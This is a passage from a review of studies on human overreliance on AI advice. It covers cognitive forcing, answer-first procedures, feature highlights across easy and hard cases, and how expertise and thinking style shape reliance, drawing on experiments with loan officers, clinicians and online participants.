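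Hoong, an economist, tested simpler risk information in a randomised experiment with loan specialists. Some saw an AI's exact risk score and others saw a coarser signal, with the cut-off chosen from a theory of how people combine the AI's information with their own. The coarser signal led to better decisions than either the exact score or no AI. This is some of the best evidence here from professionals. Loan officers differed considerably in how they decided, and Hoong found that adapting the signal to each officer could improve results further.

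Jingyi Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a method that explains in ordinary sentences why a fact-checking model is uncertain. Telling a fact-checker that two pieces of evidence conflict could be more useful than giving a confidence figure of 60%, because it suggests what to check. Researchers still need to test whether these explanations improve decisions compared with the confidence figure alone.

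### Asking for an answer first

Accepting an AI's answer is often easier than checking it, so some researchers change the procedure to make people think first. These changes are called cognitive forcing functions.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting AI advice to people recruited online, who were making decisions about nutrition. They asked people to answer before seeing the advice, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people liked the more demanding designs less, and gave the least favourable ratings to those that reduced overreliance most.

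A compulsory 30-second pause would add more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 orders. The delay might be worthwhile for a few risky decisions, but probably not for routine ones.

Later work suggests that having people answer before they see the AI's advice is a less reliable safeguard than it seemed. Cau and Spano cite several studies from 2024 suggesting that apparent gains can come from people agreeing more with the AI, including when it is wrong. For example, participants in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) classified 15 medical cases alone and then saw an AI's advice with information about its uncertainty. They were right 53% of the time alone, while the AI was right about 12 of the 15 cases.

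Accuracy rose after the advice on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong. On two of the three cases the AI got wrong, more than half of the participants had started with the right answer, but many abandoned it even though they had written it down first. Writing down an answer may have given so little protection because the AI was much better overall, so following it was usually sensible.

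Asking professionals to answer before they see the AI's advice may also address the wrong problem for some of them. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study gave a first answer and then rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. Answering first could make this worse if it strengthens their attachment to their own answer. Jin and colleagues did not test another procedure, so their study can't show whether it did.

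### Easy cases and hard cases

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feature highlights help more when the right answer is fairly obvious. In June 2023, 200 graduates recruited online guessed people's professions from biographies. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw LIME highlights on the words.

The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular of the five professions, the difficulty is

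$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

A case scores 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people are evenly divided. The 14 cases with wrong AI advice ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

Highlights made people less likely to follow wrong advice on easy cases, but the benefit shrank as cases got harder (p = 0.039). The paper's model implies that the benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people would choose the same answer. On harder cases than that, people with highlights followed slightly more wrong advice than people without them.

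The pattern is less certain for accuracy, where the corresponding test was not significant (p = 0.118). Even on easy cases, people with highlights did worse than people who had no AI, so the highlights reduced the harm from wrong advice but didn't remove it.

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study, by contrast, a highlighted path helped most when the maze was hard. Both findings can hold because a hard maze has one clear answer that takes effort to find but is easy to check once the path is highlighted, whereas a hard biography has several plausible answers and highlighted words don't show which is right. Zhang and colleagues suggest using feature highlights where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. They are more doubtful about medical diagnosis, though they did not test doctors.

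### Expertise and thinking style

Readers need some knowledge of the subject to use an explanation, but more knowledge does not always help. Wang and Yin found in 2021 that feature lists helped people rely on the AI appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in an unfamiliar one. In a 2024 study of bird identification, Morrison and colleagues found that experts were especially likely to be misled when the AI named the wrong species but gave an example that matched that species. Experts may recognise that the example fits the species and take this as a sign that the answer is right.

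Studies of professionals suggest that experience affects how they use advice, even when it comes without explanations. In 2022, Cheng and Chouldechova found that less experienced child-welfare workers followed risk scores more closely, while senior workers tended to investigate further on their own. The quality of advice may therefore matter more for junior staff. In the insulin experiment, most of the benefit went to less experienced clinicians, which is consistent with junior staff gaining more from good advice.

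Results for thinking style are less consistent. Researchers often measure need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from cognitive forcing. But in Cau and Spano's experiment with 288 volunteers, need for cognition did not significantly affect accuracy or mental effort when people saw explanations.

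*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from that loan experiment and a similar one on job applications, with 242 participants in total. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, feature lists reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among those with a high need, compared with general rules or summaries of the model.

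This result rests on only 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). The overreliance rates of 11% to 28% reported in the text are also hard to reconcile with the paper's regression, which implies rates above 60% for the job applications. Employers therefore have little basis for choosing explanations according to staff members' personalities.
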